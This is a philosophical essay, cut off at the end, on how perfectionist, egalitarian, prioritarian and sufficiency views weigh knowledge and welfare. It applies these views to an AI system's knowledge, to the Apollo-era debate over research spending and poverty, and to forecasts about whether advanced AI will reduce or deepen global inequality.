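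Suppose policy A would bring 100 people to level 5 in knowledge, while policy B would bring one person to level 100 and leave the other 99 at level 3. Squaring each person's level before adding the levels together is a simple way to give priority to greater excellence. Taking square roots instead gives priority to the worse off.

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
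| Only the highest peak counts | 5 | 100 | B |
| Priority to greater excellence (squares) | 2,500 | 10,891 | B |
| Plain sum | 500 | 397 | A |
| Priority to the worse off (square roots) | about 224 | about 181 | A |

Squaring gives fairly strong priority to greater excellence. If we raise each level to the power of 1.2 instead, gains at higher levels still count for more, but A scores higher, by about 690 to 621. So a person can think great achievements deserve extra weight and still prefer to educate everybody.

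The same rules look very different when the good is happiness. Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, says we can understand why someone might care most about the lives that achieve the most, but sees no appeal at all in maximising the happiness of the happiest people. This seems right, since few people would admire a society for making one happy person ecstatic and everyone else slightly less happy.

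### What the levels measure

These calculations assume that every step on the scale is the same size, so that going from 99 to 100 is as big an improvement as going from 9 to 10. Equal steps are hard to define for knowledge. Hurka's scoring system gives a truth an extra unit for every other truth it explains, so ten truths in a single chain, each explaining the next, are worth 55 units, and twenty are worth 210. Doubling the number of truths almost quadruples the value, even before any adding up across people. A plain sum of Hurka's units can therefore give much the same results as squaring the number of truths each person knows and adding the squares. Squaring his units before adding them would reward the same depth of knowledge twice.

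Kraut, in a review of Hurka's *The Best Things in Life*, worries that this way of measuring knowledge implies that the best lives belong to a handful of theoretical physicists and perhaps a few philosophers. A historian who has written a biography of Hitler is an expert on one country over a few decades, and may think that the events she studies resulted from unique accidents, not general laws. Hurka can reply that friendship, pleasure and achievement also make lives go well, so the historian could still have the better life overall. But he seems committed to saying that her knowledge is worth much less than the physicist's, which will surprise many people who have read good history.

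### Adding an AI system

Suppose both policies also include an AI system at level 1,000, and that it can have knowledge in whatever sense counts. If only the highest level matters, A and B become equally good, because that level is 1,000 under both, and what happens to the human beings makes no difference.

If we square the levels, the AI alone contributes 1,000,000, and the choice between A and B changes the total by less than 1%. B is still ahead, but improving the AI now matters more than almost anything we could do for the people. Raising the AI by one level adds 2,001, while raising all 100 people in A from level 5 to level 6 adds only 1,100.

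If we take the square root of each level, the AI contributes about 32. Doubling its level to 2,000 would add only about 13, roughly as much as raising 61 people from level 5 to level 6. So people who give priority to the worse off can accept that an AI's knowledge counts without having to devote everything to increasing it.

When levels are squared, the AI outweighs the humans partly because there are only a hundred of them. It would take 40,000 people at level 5 to match it, and the world has about eight billion. But software is easy to copy. Even with square roots, a thousand copies of the AI would contribute over 31,000, compared with 224 for all the people in A. Priority to the worse off therefore protects people from being outweighed by one enormous mind, but not by many. To avoid that too, one would have to hold that a thousand copies of the same knowledge are worth little more than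 one, which is plausible for knowledge but less so for happiness.

Taking the average, which might seem to avoid the problem of copies, implies that a child can make the world worse by knowing less than a computer. The average ranks A and B as the sum does, since both have a hundred people. But adding the AI raises the average in A from 5 to almost 15, and every child who then grows up to reach level 5 lowers it. In *Value Theory*, Hurka finds this kind of implication intelligible for excellence in sport or art, since many people think a career is better if it ends near its peak. It is much harder to believe about a child's knowledge.

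### Whether a society should foster the best

In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that for a society, fostering what is best is "just as important as the widespread dissemination of what is merely good enough". He accepts that this means using natural differences in talent, teaching some people at a more advanced level than others, and tolerating the resulting differences in achievement. He also thinks an egalitarian view must be wrong if it would let haute cuisine and exquisite houses disappear because only some people can have them.

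Those are poor examples, since many people wouldn't much mind losing haute cuisine. Nagel's view is more convincing for science and music. If nobody could ever again understand general relativity or play a late Beethoven quartet, it would be natural to think something important had been lost, even if everyone had a good basic education. Nagel still thinks some form of egalitarian impartiality should be the dominant value in politics, and he supports a high minimum standard of living for everyone.

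Nagel argues that people can be asked to pay taxes for achievements they may not care about, because reasonable people can agree that some things are good in themselves, and want the state to support them, without agreeing on what those things are. But a government has to choose a particular opera or telescope to fund, and people often disagree about those choices.

Rawls rejects perfectionism as a political principle. He asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own talents, social position or beliefs about how to live. They would know that they might have a religion or other commitment that they couldn't bear to put at risk. If they agreed to maximise excellence, they might later discover that their way of life ranked low and that they had to give up some freedom for the sake of art or science. Rawls thinks they would refuse this risk and choose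 equal liberty instead.

Rawls says that we can obviously compare the intrinsic value of different people's work, and that one person's is often beyond question superior. So he could agree that policy B produces more excellence and still deny that a government may impose it on the 99 people who lose by it. His argument is about what the state may do, and it leaves open which outcome is better.

On Rawls's view, a government may not subsidise universities or opera houses merely because they are intrinsically valuable if this imposes significant costs on people who get nothing in return. It may subsidise them if this helps to secure equal liberties or serves the long-term interests of the least advantaged, and citizens may also agree to tax themselves to fund them. A public programme to have AI prove theorems with no practical use would have to meet the same conditions.

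Rawls is less confident in rejecting a moderate perfectionism that treats excellence as one consideration among several. A moderate perfectionist might say that society should meet everyone's basic needs first and then set aside some resources for culture, even if spending them elsewhere would make more people happy. Rawls admits that such views are "not easy to argue against". He objects mainly that standards of excellence are too vague and contested to use in politics. He adds that people tend to fall back on them when they have no better argument, for example when they want to ban a sexual relationship as degrading but can't show that it wrongs anyone.

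This is a good reason for governments not to rank people's private lives, but a weaker reason for them not to build a telescope. Ferdman argues in *Why the Intrinsic Value of Public Goods Matters* that neutrality about how to live is appropriate in the private realm but not when a state decides which public goods to provide. Any such decision shapes the society people live in, including a decision not to fund parks or museums, which leaves citizens with fewer of them.

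### How a perfectionist can favour equality

Hurka (2021) notes in *Perfectionism* that some perfectionists have been hostile to equality while others have favoured equal material shares, and that a perfectionist's politics depend largely on which states they count as good. Knowledge is one of the more promising goods for an egalitarian. Spinoza thought that one person can gain the most important goods, such as understanding, without taking anything from anyone else.

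Policy B assumes the opposite, because one person reaches level 100 only by leaving the others two levels lower than they could have been. This is realistic for teachers' time and laboratory budgets, which people have to share, but not for discoveries. Once a physicist has understood something, she can write a textbook so that everybody else can move up without her moving down.

T. H. Green, a nineteenth-century British philosopher, made the bolder claim that inequality holds back the rich as well as the poor. This is easy to believe about friendship, which is difficult between people with very unequal power, but harder to believe about philosophy and science, since the ancient Greeks excelled at both while keeping slaves. Rawls mentions the view that these achievements justified the slavery. One can reject that appalling view and still accept that the achievements were real.

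A perfectionist who simply adds up everyone's excellence might also find that spreading resources widely produces the largest sum. Great inequality wastes talent, since a child who might have become a fine biologist can't do so without learning to read. But Rawls points out that this argument reliably supports equality only if money spent on highly talented people achieves less and less as they get more of it, and he sees little reason to expect this. Their contribution might keep growing indefinitely, in which case the largest sum could require giving a few people far greater opportunities than everyone else.

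So a perfectionist who wants equality to be secure probably needs to value it separately and let it limit the pursuit of excellence. How far governments should pursue excellence is also a practical question. Hurka (2024) devoted the last of his three lectures in *2023 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics* to knowledge and achievement as goals of public policy.

### Whether inequality is bad in itself

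Most objections to unequal wealth don't depend on equality being good in itself. Inequality can cause conflict and envy, and put some people in the power of others. Scanlon's *The Diversity of Objections to Inequality* suggests that when people move from the idea that everyone deserves equal consideration to the idea that everyone should have equal shares, they usually rely on other values, most of them not essentially egalitarian.

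In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit isolates the view that inequality is bad in itself by imagining a time before anyone has crossed the Atlantic. Half the world's people have a well-being level of 100 and the other half have 200, but neither half knows that the other exists, so there can be no envy or domination between them. He asks whether it would be better if everyone were at 145, even though this would lower the average. Anyone who says yes because it removes the inequality must think that inequality is bad apart from its effects.

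Parfit's main objection to this view is that it implies there is something good about levelling down. Suppose a disaster destroys everything the better off have beyond what other people have, and helps nobody. If inequality is bad in itself, the disaster has made the world better in one way by removing it. On this view, it would also be better in one way if all sighted people went blind, even if this helped no one who was already blind.

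Egalitarians can answer that levelling down would be terrible overall, because they care about well-being as well as equality. Parfit (2012) replies that a theory can still be implausible because of what it counts as an improvement in even one respect, and he thinks most of us see nothing good at all in blinding people.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that the objection is much less damaging than people suppose. It gets much of its force from the idea that nothing can be better in any way unless it is better for someone. But anyone who thinks that an unread theorem makes the world better has already rejected that idea, so they can't use it against egalitarians. They can still deny that equality has impersonal value, but they need a different reason.

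### Priority to the worse off

Parfit describes an alternative that avoids levelling down. On what he calls the Priority View, "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He uses an analogy with altitude to distinguish this from a belief in equality. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe because of how high they are, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, benefits to badly off people would matter just as much if nobody were better off. Levelling down benefits no one, so on this view there is nothing good about it.

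The view leaves open how much priority to give the worse off. Parfit takes an example from Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. If the family moves to the city, the healthy child will be at level 20 and the other, who can get special treatment there, at level 10. In the suburbs they will be at 25 and 9. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, although the first would gain more from the suburbs. One way to give priority to the worse off is to add the square roots of these levels, but this gives 8 for the suburbs and about 7.6 for the city. So someone who thinks the family should move to the city because the second child's needs are more urgent has to give that child even more priority than square roots do.

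It also isn't obvious who counts as worse off. A rich person with a painful illness may be worse off now than a healthy poor person, but better off over their lives as a whole. Parfit imagines a choice between treating such an illness in the rich, with little success, and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. Everyone involved would prefer a holiday to that amount of relief. If we still think the treatment should come first, we are giving priority to urgent needs rather than to people whose lives go worse. Parfit doesn't think this absurd, but he sets it aside as a different view.

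### Having enough

The Priority View implies that a benefit to a millionaire matters more than the same benefit to a billionaire, though many people think neither has any special claim on us. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, raises difficulties of this kind and appeals to compassion instead. We feel compassion for people who are struggling, but it seems to stop once they have enough. This leads to the sufficiency view, which holds that what matters most is that everyone has enough.

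Much then depends on how much is enough. If we want as many people as possible to have enough, and enough is level 4, policy A is far better than policy B because everyone reaches that level under A. If enough is level 50, B is better, because one person reaches it and under A nobody does. That is a strange result for a view based on compassion. Adding up how far people fall short avoids it and makes A slightly better again, with a total shortfall of 4,500 to B's 4,653.

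In *Equality, priority or what?*, Temkin (2003) responds to people who want to replace equality and priority with sufficiency or compassion. Distribution seems to matter somewhat even among people who have enough. For example, it is hard to believe that it makes no difference whether a windfall goes to a schoolteacher who has enough or to a billionaire.

Hurka thinks the idea of having enough applies much better to pleasure than to knowledge or achievement. If you have had a good lunch, you might enjoy a free chocolate bar, but you do nothing wrong by not fetching one, and neither does a bystander who doesn't fetch it for you. But Bach or Einstein could have reached any sensible threshold of achievement with little effort, and Hurka finds it unacceptable to say that they had no duty to do more.

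This is persuasive about what Bach should have done with his talent, but less so about what other people should have spent on him. Bach may have had a duty to keep composing even if a city with little money should have spent it on teaching poor children to read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a successful life may need only a certain amount of goods such as friendship and knowledge. That seems reasonable for most people's lives, though it would be odd to say that mathematics as a whole needs only a certain amount of knowledge.

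### Why a dollar does more for a poor person

An extra thousand dollars usually does more for a poor person, who may spend it on medicine, than for a rich person, who may hardly notice it. Utilitarians therefore have a strong reason to want money to go to the poor, even though they give nobody priority. People often confuse this fact about money with priority to the worse off.

Suppose, for illustration, that a person's well-being is the square root of their income in thousands of dollars. Someone earning $1,000 has a well-being of 1 and needs another $3,000 to reach 2. Someone earning $100,000 has a well-being of 10 and needs another $21,000 to reach 11. The same improvement costs seven times as much for the rich person, so it makes sense to help the poor person first even if both improvements matter equally. On the Priority View, the poor person's improvement would matter more even if both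 cost the same.

Parfit distinguishes two claims: resources have diminishing marginal utility, and utility has diminishing marginal moral importance. The first is a generalisation about the world and has exceptions. For example, a poor man's chronic illness might prevent him from enjoying most of what money can buy, while a healthy, slightly richer neighbour would get more out of an extra thousand dollars. A utilitarian should give the money to the neighbour, but someone who holds the Priority View might well give it to the sick man, because a small benefit to him could matter more than a larger one to the neighbour.

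The exceptions may be common with knowledge. A trained mathematician will usually learn more from an hour with a difficult proof than a beginner will, because she already knows most of what it relies on. A person can therefore consistently want extra money to go mainly to the poor and advanced training in mathematics to go mainly to people who are already good at it.

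## What poverty and inequality add to the case for or against advanced AI

A government that pays for research could have spent the same money on food. People argued about this choice long before today's AI, and the best-known argument took place in a field in Florida on 15 July 1969, the day before Apollo 11 left for the Moon.

### Apollo and the poor

Ralph Abernathy, Martin Luther King's successor as head of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, led 25 poor families to the Kennedy Space Center with farm wagons and four mules. The Moon programme cost $25.4 billion in 1973 dollars, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*, at a time when 31.1% of African Americans and 9.5% of white Americans were poor. Abernathy told Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, that the money should go to feeding people instead.

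Paine answered that if NASA could solve the country's poverty by not pushing the launch button, "we would not push that button". But he denied that cancelling the launch would end poverty, which he said was so great a problem that it made Apollo "look like child's play".

The protesters made three modest requests, according to History News Network: that ten families be allowed to watch the launch, that NASA support the fight against poverty, and that its technical staff work on hunger. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quotes another protester, Hosea Williams, as saying, "We do not oppose the Moon shot." Abernathy said his group was as proud of America's achievements in space as anybody.

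Both sides therefore thought the landing was worth something and poverty mattered more. They disagreed about whether the landing came at the expense of the poor. Victoria Mares, who ran a poverty programme in Michigan, compared the government to a father who buys himself another set of electric trains while his family has no shoes. The comparison works only if the government would otherwise have spent the money on the poor. Sylvia Drew Ivie, a civil rights lawyer at the time of the landing, told Smithsonian Magazine fifty years later that the country had enough money for both and lacked only the desire. If she is right, cancelling Apollo might not have helped the poor.

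In 1970 Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun in Zambia, put the same question to Ernst Stuhlinger, a senior NASA scientist working on a piloted mission to Mars. How could he suggest spending billions of dollars on it when so many children were starving?

Stuhlinger (1970), in *Why Explore Space?*, replies with a "supposedly true" story about a German count some 400 years earlier. The count gave a large part of his income to the poor, but he also paid a man to grind lenses and look at tiny creatures through them. The townspeople, who were suffering from the plague, were furious. But this work and similar work elsewhere led to the microscope, which Stuhlinger says did more for medicine than any other invention. He concludes that the count relieved far more suffering by paying for lenses than he could have by giving all his spare money to the town.

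The rest of the letter is about Stuhlinger's own time. Space exploration took 1.6% of the federal budget, or about $30 a year from an average taxpayer. If Congress had rejected NASA's budget, it wouldn't automatically have sent this money to hungry children. Satellites could help farmers by monitoring soil, rainfall and crops, and cooperation in space might help countries trust each other enough to accept food from abroad. The programme also produced about a thousand technical innovations a year that people could use on Earth, including in sewing machines and medical instruments.

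Nearly all of this is about usefulness. Even when Stuhlinger turns to basic science, he says we need more of it to improve the conditions of human life, and mentions hunger and disease. He calls research on moons and planets "truly magnificent", but only to explain how it draws people into science. This fits Sidgwick's view that people usually defend such research by its possible uses.

Defending research by its usefulness invites comparison with other ways of helping, and the letter is weaker on this point. Stuhlinger picked the count's story because he knew the research had proved useful. Nobody defends research budgets with stories about the counts who paid for alchemists. Scientists didn't identify the plague bacterium until 1894, about three centuries later, so none of the angry townspeople gained anything from the lenses. The benefits of crop satellites are a good reason to build them,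 but not obviously a reason to go to Mars. Stuhlinger replies that engineers often make more progress by aiming at a difficult goal than by tackling a practical problem directly. This is sometimes true, but he gives no figures to show that a voyage to Mars would reduce hunger more than a direct attempt would.

An appeal to intrinsic value would fill one gap in the letter. If knowledge is good in itself, Apollo achieved something even without its practical benefits. Scientists think the Moon formed when a planet-sized body hit the young Earth, largely because of the rocks brought back from it. This discovery probably hasn't fed anyone, but Stuhlinger could have said it was worth having anyway.

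He would then have needed to say how much the knowledge was worth. If the money would otherwise have saved starving children, the knowledge would have to be worth more than their lives, and none of the arguments for intrinsic value comes close to showing that. But if the money would otherwise have stayed with taxpayers, the knowledge would only have to be worth more than what each of them would have bought with $30. So the appeal to intrinsic value helps most when the poor wouldn't have received the money.

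Timing also matters, because we could still discover how the Moon formed in a hundred years, but we could not go back and feed a child who starved this year. If knowledge is good for whoever has it, people who die before the discovery do lose something, but that loss is small compared with starving. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake can therefore still put relieving hunger ahead of such research, and ahead of using AI to prove theorems that have no practical use.

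### Whether the benefits belong to everyone

Stuhlinger expected useful inventions to reach the people who needed them, but inventors sometimes prevent this. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The family kept the forceps secret for more than three generations to protect its business. By contrast, when Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the design without royalties. The belt has since saved roughly 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

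In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) use these examples to introduce their central claim that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies. They mean technologies that could transform many aspects of life and do enormous good, and they expect AI to be one. A theoretical opportunity to benefit isn't enough, because a free chatbot does nothing for a person who has no electricity and no one to use it on her behalf.

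They support the claim with figures from international organisations. According to the World Bank, about 800 million people, or one in ten, live on the equivalent of less than $3 a day. Hunger affects 650 million people, and 150 million children are stunted. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Two billion people have no internet access, so they can't directly use an online AI system, even a free one.

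Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments. The first is based on unmet need. It relies on the idea that everyone has a right to basic goods such as food, health care and education, which is more modest than the right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits" in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If a technology is the only way, or the best feasible one, to provide these goods, people have a claim to it. They admit that most uses of AI don't yet meet this condition. But they add that what people can claim as a basic right depends partly on what the technology of their time makes possible, so the claim could grow as AI improves.

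One objection is that governments, not engineers, are responsible for human rights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when governments fail, the responsibility can pass to whoever is most able to help. A second objection is that this argument no longer applies once everyone's basic needs are met. They accept this and rely on the other arguments beyond that point.

The next argument is that if we can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to ourselves, we ought to do it. Advanced AI, however, is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that we should judge a cost in relation to the good it does. But this would require people of modest means to give away nearly everything they own whenever others would gain vastly more. They had adopted the weaker principle partly to avoid such demands, which critics of utilitarian-style morality find excessive. They acknowledge that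 some philosophers think the absolute cost always matters. On either view, though, a company making enormous profits may be able to afford to share the benefits widely.

They also argue that it's unfair for people's prospects to depend so much on where they were born, and that those who have been lucky should help correct this. Their reasons for doing so with technology rather than money are that rich countries aren't transferring enough money and that access to technology affects people's opportunities for a long time.

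Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's most distinctive argument is about the "global tree of knowledge", the stock of ideas and methods that people have built up over thousands of years. AI depends on much of this stock, including the logic of Leibniz and Boole. They think that developers who draw on it are taking part in a shared practice whose rules require them to give something back.

Robert Nozick held that people don't generally owe anything for benefits they passively receive. If your neighbours broadcast music over a public address system and you happen to enjoy it, he argued, you don't have to spend a day running the system. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers aren't passive, because they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. This is a good reply to Nozick, but it doesn't establish whom the developers should repay. Some contributors to that knowledge,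 such as Leibniz, are dead, and it isn't obvious why a debt to them should go to a farmer in Malawi.

Even if Leibniz left his ideas to everybody, making the farmer as much his heir as any company is, she can't complain that a company using Boole's logic has taken her share. Knowledge, unlike land, can be used by the company and still leave just as much for her.

A second version of the argument concerns people who contribute to AI now. Miners dig up its raw materials, teachers educate its engineers, and taxpayers fund the roads, power lines and universities it relies on. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say all of them should get something back. Some small children and remote islanders have probably contributed nothing, but they reply that nobody can trace the contributions in detail, so the best practical policy is to make sure everyone benefits.

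This seems reasonable as a policy, but rewarding contributions isn't the same as helping the poor. A computer scientist in Boston has contributed much more to AI than the farmer in Malawi, so this argument gives the scientist a stronger claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that some people may deserve more than others. If the poor should come first, it must be for a reason other than their contributions.

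The last argument is that the global economy is unjust, and that those who benefit from it or can improve it should help make it just. For example, the present rules let whoever controls a country sell its natural resources, even if ordinary citizens gain nothing. The strength of this argument depends partly on how much of the world's poverty such rules cause, which is a question for economists.

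| Argument | Who has the strongest claim | Does the claim survive once everyone has enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human rights | People without basic goods | No |
| Doing great good at small cost | People who would gain most | Yes |
| Luck of birth | People born with the worst prospects | Yes, while birth still affects prospects |
| Tree of knowledge | People who contributed most | Yes |
| Unjust global economy | People harmed by its rules | Yes, while the injustice lasts |

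Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, asks a lot of companies like his employer. He and Kasirzadeh want developers to design AI for people whom markets have served badly, and they favour investment in the infrastructure that poor countries need to run it. They leave open whether people should receive the benefits through free access, subsidies, ordinary sales or a fund that shares AI profits with everyone. In their view, inventors may still earn more than others, as long as they don't keep all the benefits.

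Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that developers owe everyone "something significant", but not how much. A company might therefore claim to have done its part by offering a free chatbot, although they doubt that markets alone will be enough. Their argument is about how to share the benefits of a technology that does great good. It doesn't show that anyone should build advanced AI, or build it quickly, and a person who wants AI companies to stop work tomorrow could accept all five arguments.

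### Whether AI is the fastest way to end poverty

Showing that poverty is a reason to build advanced AI requires a forecast of what AI will do for the poor. Amodei gives an optimistic one in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He starts by noting that GDP per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He says it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI made life better in rich countries and did little for poor ones.

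He is most hopeful about health. Top-down campaigns eradicated smallpox, and he expects AI to plan such campaigns better than people do. AI might also provide treatments that are easier to distribute, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

Amodei is less confident about economic growth. His "dream scenario" is that developing economies grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. He emphasises that 20% is a goal, not what he expects by default.

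Even this dream would achieve a little less than he suggests. He says it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person, about $13,000, in five to ten years. At 20% growth a year, a starting income of $2,000 per person becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. If the population also grows by 2.5% a year, income per person reaches only about $9,700 after ten. He adds that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake the present American level, about $75,000. To reach that in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,000, and most developing countries are well below that. Still, if ordinary people shared in it, growth on this scale would lift an enormous number of them out of poverty.

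If AI will save millions of lives a year once it arrives, each year of delay seems to mean millions of preventable deaths. Amodei takes this concern seriously in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and says that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". He still argues for slowing down, because he thinks AI is advancing faster than companies can learn to control it.

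Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts poverty reduction among AI's "incredible" benefits and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks it will take many years, not one or two, to make the risk very small.

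This disagreement is mostly about facts. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would save five million lives a year, and that a year's delay would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point. A tenth of a percent of eight billion people is eight million, so the delay would prevent more deaths on average than it caused, even ignoring future generations. If the delay reduced the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. Caring more about the poor doesn't settle which figure is closer to the truth, and the disaster would kill them too.

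Delaying advanced AI may also harm the poor less than it seems to. Amodei points out that many existing treatments still haven't reached everyone who needs them. Discovering a new drug would not save a child who dies today because nobody delivered a cheap existing one. AI might improve delivery as well, but governments and charities can do a lot about it now. As with Apollo, the problem persists partly because people with money haven't chosen to solve it.

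### Whether the gains will go to the owners of capital

The opposite forecast is that AI will make a few people and countries extremely rich and leave everyone else behind. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel give the most detailed version in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). They begin with economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing without strong redistribution, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings.

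Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Extra equipment is of little use without more workers to use it, so when rich people invested in more equipment, each extra piece earned less, and workers earned more because they were scarcer relative to equipment. This limited how far inequality could grow. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports their view that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour, at least in the American economy.

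Advanced AI and robots could remove this limit, because robots can use the hammers. If machines can do every job, Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to owners of capital to rise towards 100%. That share has historically been between 20% and 40% in developed countries, with the rest going to workers.

People's incomes would then depend on what they owned. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and those with a little often have much of it in a house, which can't be used to build robots. To illustrate their argument, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income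 might settle at 0.95, though this is not an estimate from data. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich went on saving more and earning higher returns, inequality would keep growing.

The outlook for poor countries is even worse. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than the richest countries, because imported equipment made their many underemployed workers much more productive. If machines can run without workers, poor countries will lose this advantage, and each country's relative income will depend mainly on how much capital per person it had at the start. Natural resources would help some countries, but they account for only about 5% of the world's income.

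Patel put this problem to Amodei in an interview in early 2026. Amodei agreed that growth will come easily but distributing its benefits will be hard. He suggested building data centres in Africa and helping to start AI-driven drug companies in developing countries. This would help, but a running data centre needs few workers, so its host country would gain mainly by taxing or owning it. Trammell and Patel expect automation to make taxing it harder, because robot factories can go almost anywhere and countries will compete to attract them. Who owns the data centres therefore matters more than where they are.

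Amodei's forecast has become more like theirs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". He proposes wage insurance and incentives for employers to keep their staff. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income, funded by taxes on relevant companies or capital gains. He writes mainly about American policy, though, and an American basic income would not help a garment worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to robots in American factories.

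He has also promised to share his own wealth. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, reports that he and his cofounders made this pledge because they fear "wealth concentration that will break society". The pledge is generous but a poor substitute for a tax, because donors choose who benefits and, if Trammell and Patel are right, the fortunes of people who don't donate will keep growing.

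One reason to doubt the gloomier forecast is that automation may not be complete. Trammell and Patel accept that if some important goods and services still need human workers, demand for those workers could soar and labour's share of income could even rise. If machines did everything except nursing, for example, nurses might be very well paid. According to TBPN Digest (2026), the economist Samuel Hammond expects productivity to grow by 5–10% a year through the late 2030s and services provided by people to keep their value. On that forecast, many people could earn good wages for years to come. No country has automated all its work, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen if one did.

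Another reply is that governments could redistribute the money. Trammell and Patel agree, and think this should become easier in one way, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work hard. They recommend a progressive tax on capital, coordinated across the world so that owners can't avoid it by moving their investments. This would slow growth. In a note added in January 2026, they say that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everybody, could avoid slowing growth in a simple model of an automated economy. But it would still let a few people end up owning all the capital. Voters might therefore have to choose between faster growth and spreading economic power more widely.

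According to TBPN Digest, the technology analyst Ben Thompson offers a third reply, asking whether inequality matters if robots produce everything you want. He also thinks people keep comparing themselves with others even when they have plenty. If so, many will be unhappy in a rich but unequal world, though that is much less serious than being hungry. But the question assumes that the robots will produce things for you. If you own no robots and nobody will pay you to work, you will have to rely on someone else's generosity or on the government.

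### When people in poor countries use AI

Giving people access to AI doesn't guarantee that they will all gain. In a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some owners a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. On average the adviser made no difference, but equal access to it widened the gap between stronger and weaker businesses. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the adviser, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

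A trial in Nigeria was more encouraging. Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested after-school English sessions in which secondary-school students used an AI tutor, also based on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. After six weeks, these students scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than students without the sessions, a large effect for such a short programme. Some of the gain may have come from the extra hours of study rather than the AI.

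Both trials used models that are now far out of date, and a better AI adviser might have helped the struggling Kenyan businesses too. In the Turkish experiment, an ordinary chatbot harmed exam results but a tutoring version did not. Together, the three studies suggest that how people use AI matters a great deal. They don't test either of the big forecasts, because a trial with a few hundred people can't show what happens to wages when a whole economy automates.

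### Facts and values

People who disagree about AI and poverty may disagree about what will happen, about how much the poor should count, or both. We can separate these disagreements by imagining three futures, ten years from now, for two people, one with the average income in sub-Saharan Africa and one with the average income in the United States.

| | Poorer person's income | Richer person's income | Ratio |
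| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | $2,000 | $75,000 | 37.5 |
| Everyone grows at the same fast rate | $20,000 | $750,000 | 37.5 |
| Slower growth, but the poor catch up | $12,400 | $150,000 | about 12 |
| Fast growth that bypasses the poor | $2,000 | $750,000 | 375 |

Which of these futures AI would bring about is a question of fact. Amodei hopes for something like the one in which the poor catch up. Trammell and Patel forecast that countries' relative incomes would stay roughly where they started, which is closest to the future in which everyone's income grows at the same rate. But for people who own nothing, they forecast something closer to the future that bypasses the poor, unless governments redistribute.

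If the poor catch up, they are better off than if growth bypasses them, but the rich person has much less. Which outcome is better depends partly on values and partly on a factual question, how quickly extra money stops improving a person's life. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, catching up gives a slightly higher total, about 3.6 doublings against 3.3. If well-being is instead the square root of income in thousands of dollars, growth that bypasses the poor gives a much higher total, 28.8 against 15.8. Taking square roots again, to give the worse off moderate priority, doesn't reverse this result. Someone who still prefers catching up has to give the poor even more priority, or hold that it matters most that everyone has enough.

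Suppose a rich person and a poor person would both be better off if their incomes grew at the same fast rate than if growth were slower and the poor person caught up. Anyone who cares only about how well off people are should then prefer the faster growth, even if they give priority to the worse off. To prefer the slower growth, someone would have to think either that inequality is bad in itself or that it will have bad effects.

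The second reason may be more important. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei worries AI will create personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and give their owners too much political influence. Trammell and Patel point out that a ruling elite with a robot army could put down a revolution without popular support. If they are right, the poor might soon lose their $20,000.

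## How these value judgements change the verdict on advanced AI

Two people who agree about everything AI will do can still disagree about whether to build it quickly. We can see how much values alone can change the verdict by inventing one forecast and varying only what counts as good.

### One forecast, several verdicts

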